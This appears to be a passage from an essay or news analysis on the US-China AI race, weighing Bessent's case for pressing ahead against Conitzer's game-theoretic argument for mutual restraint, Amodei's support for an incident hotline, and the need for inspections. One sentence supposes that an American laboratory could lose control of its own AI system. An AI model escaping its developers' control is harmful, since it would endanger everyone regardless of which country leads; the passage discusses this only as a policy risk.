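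Bessent's argument assumes that China would carry on if America stopped, and that falling behind is worse than any accident. The second assumption is doubtful if an American laboratory could lose control of its own system, because being ahead would not protect America from that. The first may be true now but could change. Conitzer's game theory suggests that if one reckless developer is enough to endanger everyone, both countries might hold back once each had reliable evidence that the other was doing so. Amodei wants such an arrangement while keeping export controls on chips, and has praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would help after an accident, but proving that no secret training run is under way would require inspections, which neither government has agreed to.
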